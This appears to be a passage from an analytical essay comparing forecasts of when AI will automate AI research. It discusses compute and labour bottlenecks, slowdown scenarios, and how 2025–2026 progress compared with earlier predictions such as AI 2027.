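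This formula may be too optimistic, because it lets labour replace chips without limit. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week. Agents can choose better experiments, catch errors before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. Once agents do these things well, thinking of 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 adds little, and only more chips would help. Experiments may also become more expensive, since researchers have to test some methods at large scale to learn whether they work.

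One study tried to measure how well labour can replace computation from how companies responded to changing prices, but its results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's report on Anthropic gives some evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computation also grows faster. Progress sped up even though growth in training computation did not. But the report doesn't test the more moderate view that computation will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

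Acceleration can also stop because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one step ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55. Making that step a hundred times cheaper brings the total to 50.5, and no improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration that stops this way a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

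Some of the current growth in research effort may be a spurt of this kind. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Once that share passes 1%, it cannot grow 100-fold again, because it would exceed 100%.

### If growth in computation slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the only thing limiting research. Computation then matters twice, because it pays both for larger training runs and for the experiments that lead to better methods. In this model,

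growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of computation

where c is a constant. If computation grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

The constant c comes from the period up to 2025, when OpenAI's computation and its models' time horizons both grew at fairly steady rates. If human researchers are included, halving the growth of computation slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model's assumptions rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because AI labour can't relieve a shortage of chips.

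As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of training computation. A tenfold increase in computation lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold in both families, as the model requires, though the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models.

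They then used OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon would reach one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of their growth falls in the slow period. If returns to computation shrink for larger models, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

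These dates are based on the old doubling time of seven months, and progress has since been faster. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours. Those doublings would take 12 months at a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 24 months if slower growth in computation raised the doubling time to seven months.

Anthropic's recent progress also doesn't fit the strict rule, because its models improved faster without faster growth in training computation. The rule could still hold over longer periods if the extra labour from AI raises research effort only once, after which growth in computation would again determine the rate of progress.

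### Four dates and the assumptions behind them

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times, and each change shows how much they depend on a few assumptions. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model's central dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work), according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

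By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved the median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Apart from the faster trend in time horizons, the main change was that Kokotajlo now thought an AI could replace a company's programmers once it had an 80% time horizon of one year, instead of three.

The model also required an assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier or harder than the last. Changing that assumption alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

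In August the group therefore gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace them once the speed-up reached 20-fold. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the date would be about May 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030. The calculation assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last.

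METR's report on Anthropic led forecasters to revise their dates again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland's previous median for this was about 2030.

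They used several methods to reach their estimate of 2027. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Running their full model and keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives February 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

The forecast therefore depends on the recent pace lasting about another year and the remaining research skills improving along with the rest, but not on a self-sustaining loop. If the recent pace is a growth spurt that ends early, the predicted outcome would come later. The agreement between methods is also weaker than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said METR's redacted report "is missing too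 much".

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. Davidson thinks full automation is nearer than before, but that progress might not keep accelerating afterwards.

Thomas Kwa forecasts a later date in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which reduces the AI Futures model to eight parameters and uses deliberately cautious assumptions. The model predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in late 2032 if computation and algorithms keep improving at their early 2026 rates. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

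Kwa's date depends on past gains repeating at about the same rate while AI gradually takes over more of the work. METR (2026) explains that the model treats programming and research judgement as one skill, so it leaves out any extra acceleration from AI with better judgement than people. Kwa's date also depends on computation growing quickly for several more years, whereas the 2027 forecast hardly does. A slowdown from 2028, like the one in OpenAI's plans, would therefore delay Kwa's date much more than the 2027 forecast's.

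The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Earlier work by Erdil and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that past software progress was not self-sustaining without further feedback, and argued that a shortage of good data could hold models back. If those views explain the 2040 date, Erdil expects that gains in one field will carry over poorly to others and that developers will therefore have to keep paying for new data and computation.

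The four forecasts concern different milestones, which accounts for part of the spread:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coding | May 2031 | AI speeds up research only modestly before it automates coding |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | The recent faster pace continues |
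| Kwa, February 2026 | More than 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 | The pace of early 2026 continues, along with growth in computation |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Probably that new fields need new data and computation |

### How earlier forecasts compare with 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the numerical predictions in the *AI 2027* scenario with actual progress in 2025. Although Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, they found that progress had been slower than predicted, at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

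AI's speed-up of research was at first only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, according to a passage quoted by Second Thoughts, while the leading AI company's revenue was at 80% of its predicted level and later exceeded it. By November, if METR's estimate is right, the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

The group's more cautious model did not predict this. As late as August 2026, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The model's dates had moved later in December 2025 because of an assumption that AI would help only modestly before it automated coding. That assumption seems to have been wrong at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

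Forecasts of a slowdown also did poorly in 2026. Some forecasters predicted that computing limits on reinforcement learning would slow progress sharply, but this had not happened by November. However, Naam criticises both *AI 2027* and METR's trend as too optimistic about real work at OpenAI.

Part of the difficulty is that progress varied so much between kinds of task. Greenblatt expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that they were about 20 times longer, and possibly well over 100 times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the post estimates horizons one-half to one-third as long as on METR's tasks, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

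In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this timeline was unlikely. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but the predicted date was probably too early, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

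For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) estimated in August 2025 how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, a question that remains open. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' barely changed.

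The question counts progress from both computation and better methods, and requires two years of progress to match the six years from 2018 to 2024. A doubling at one company for one year falls well short of that. If the two years are 2027 and 2028, the leading models would have to improve on average three times as fast as they did from 2018 to 2024.
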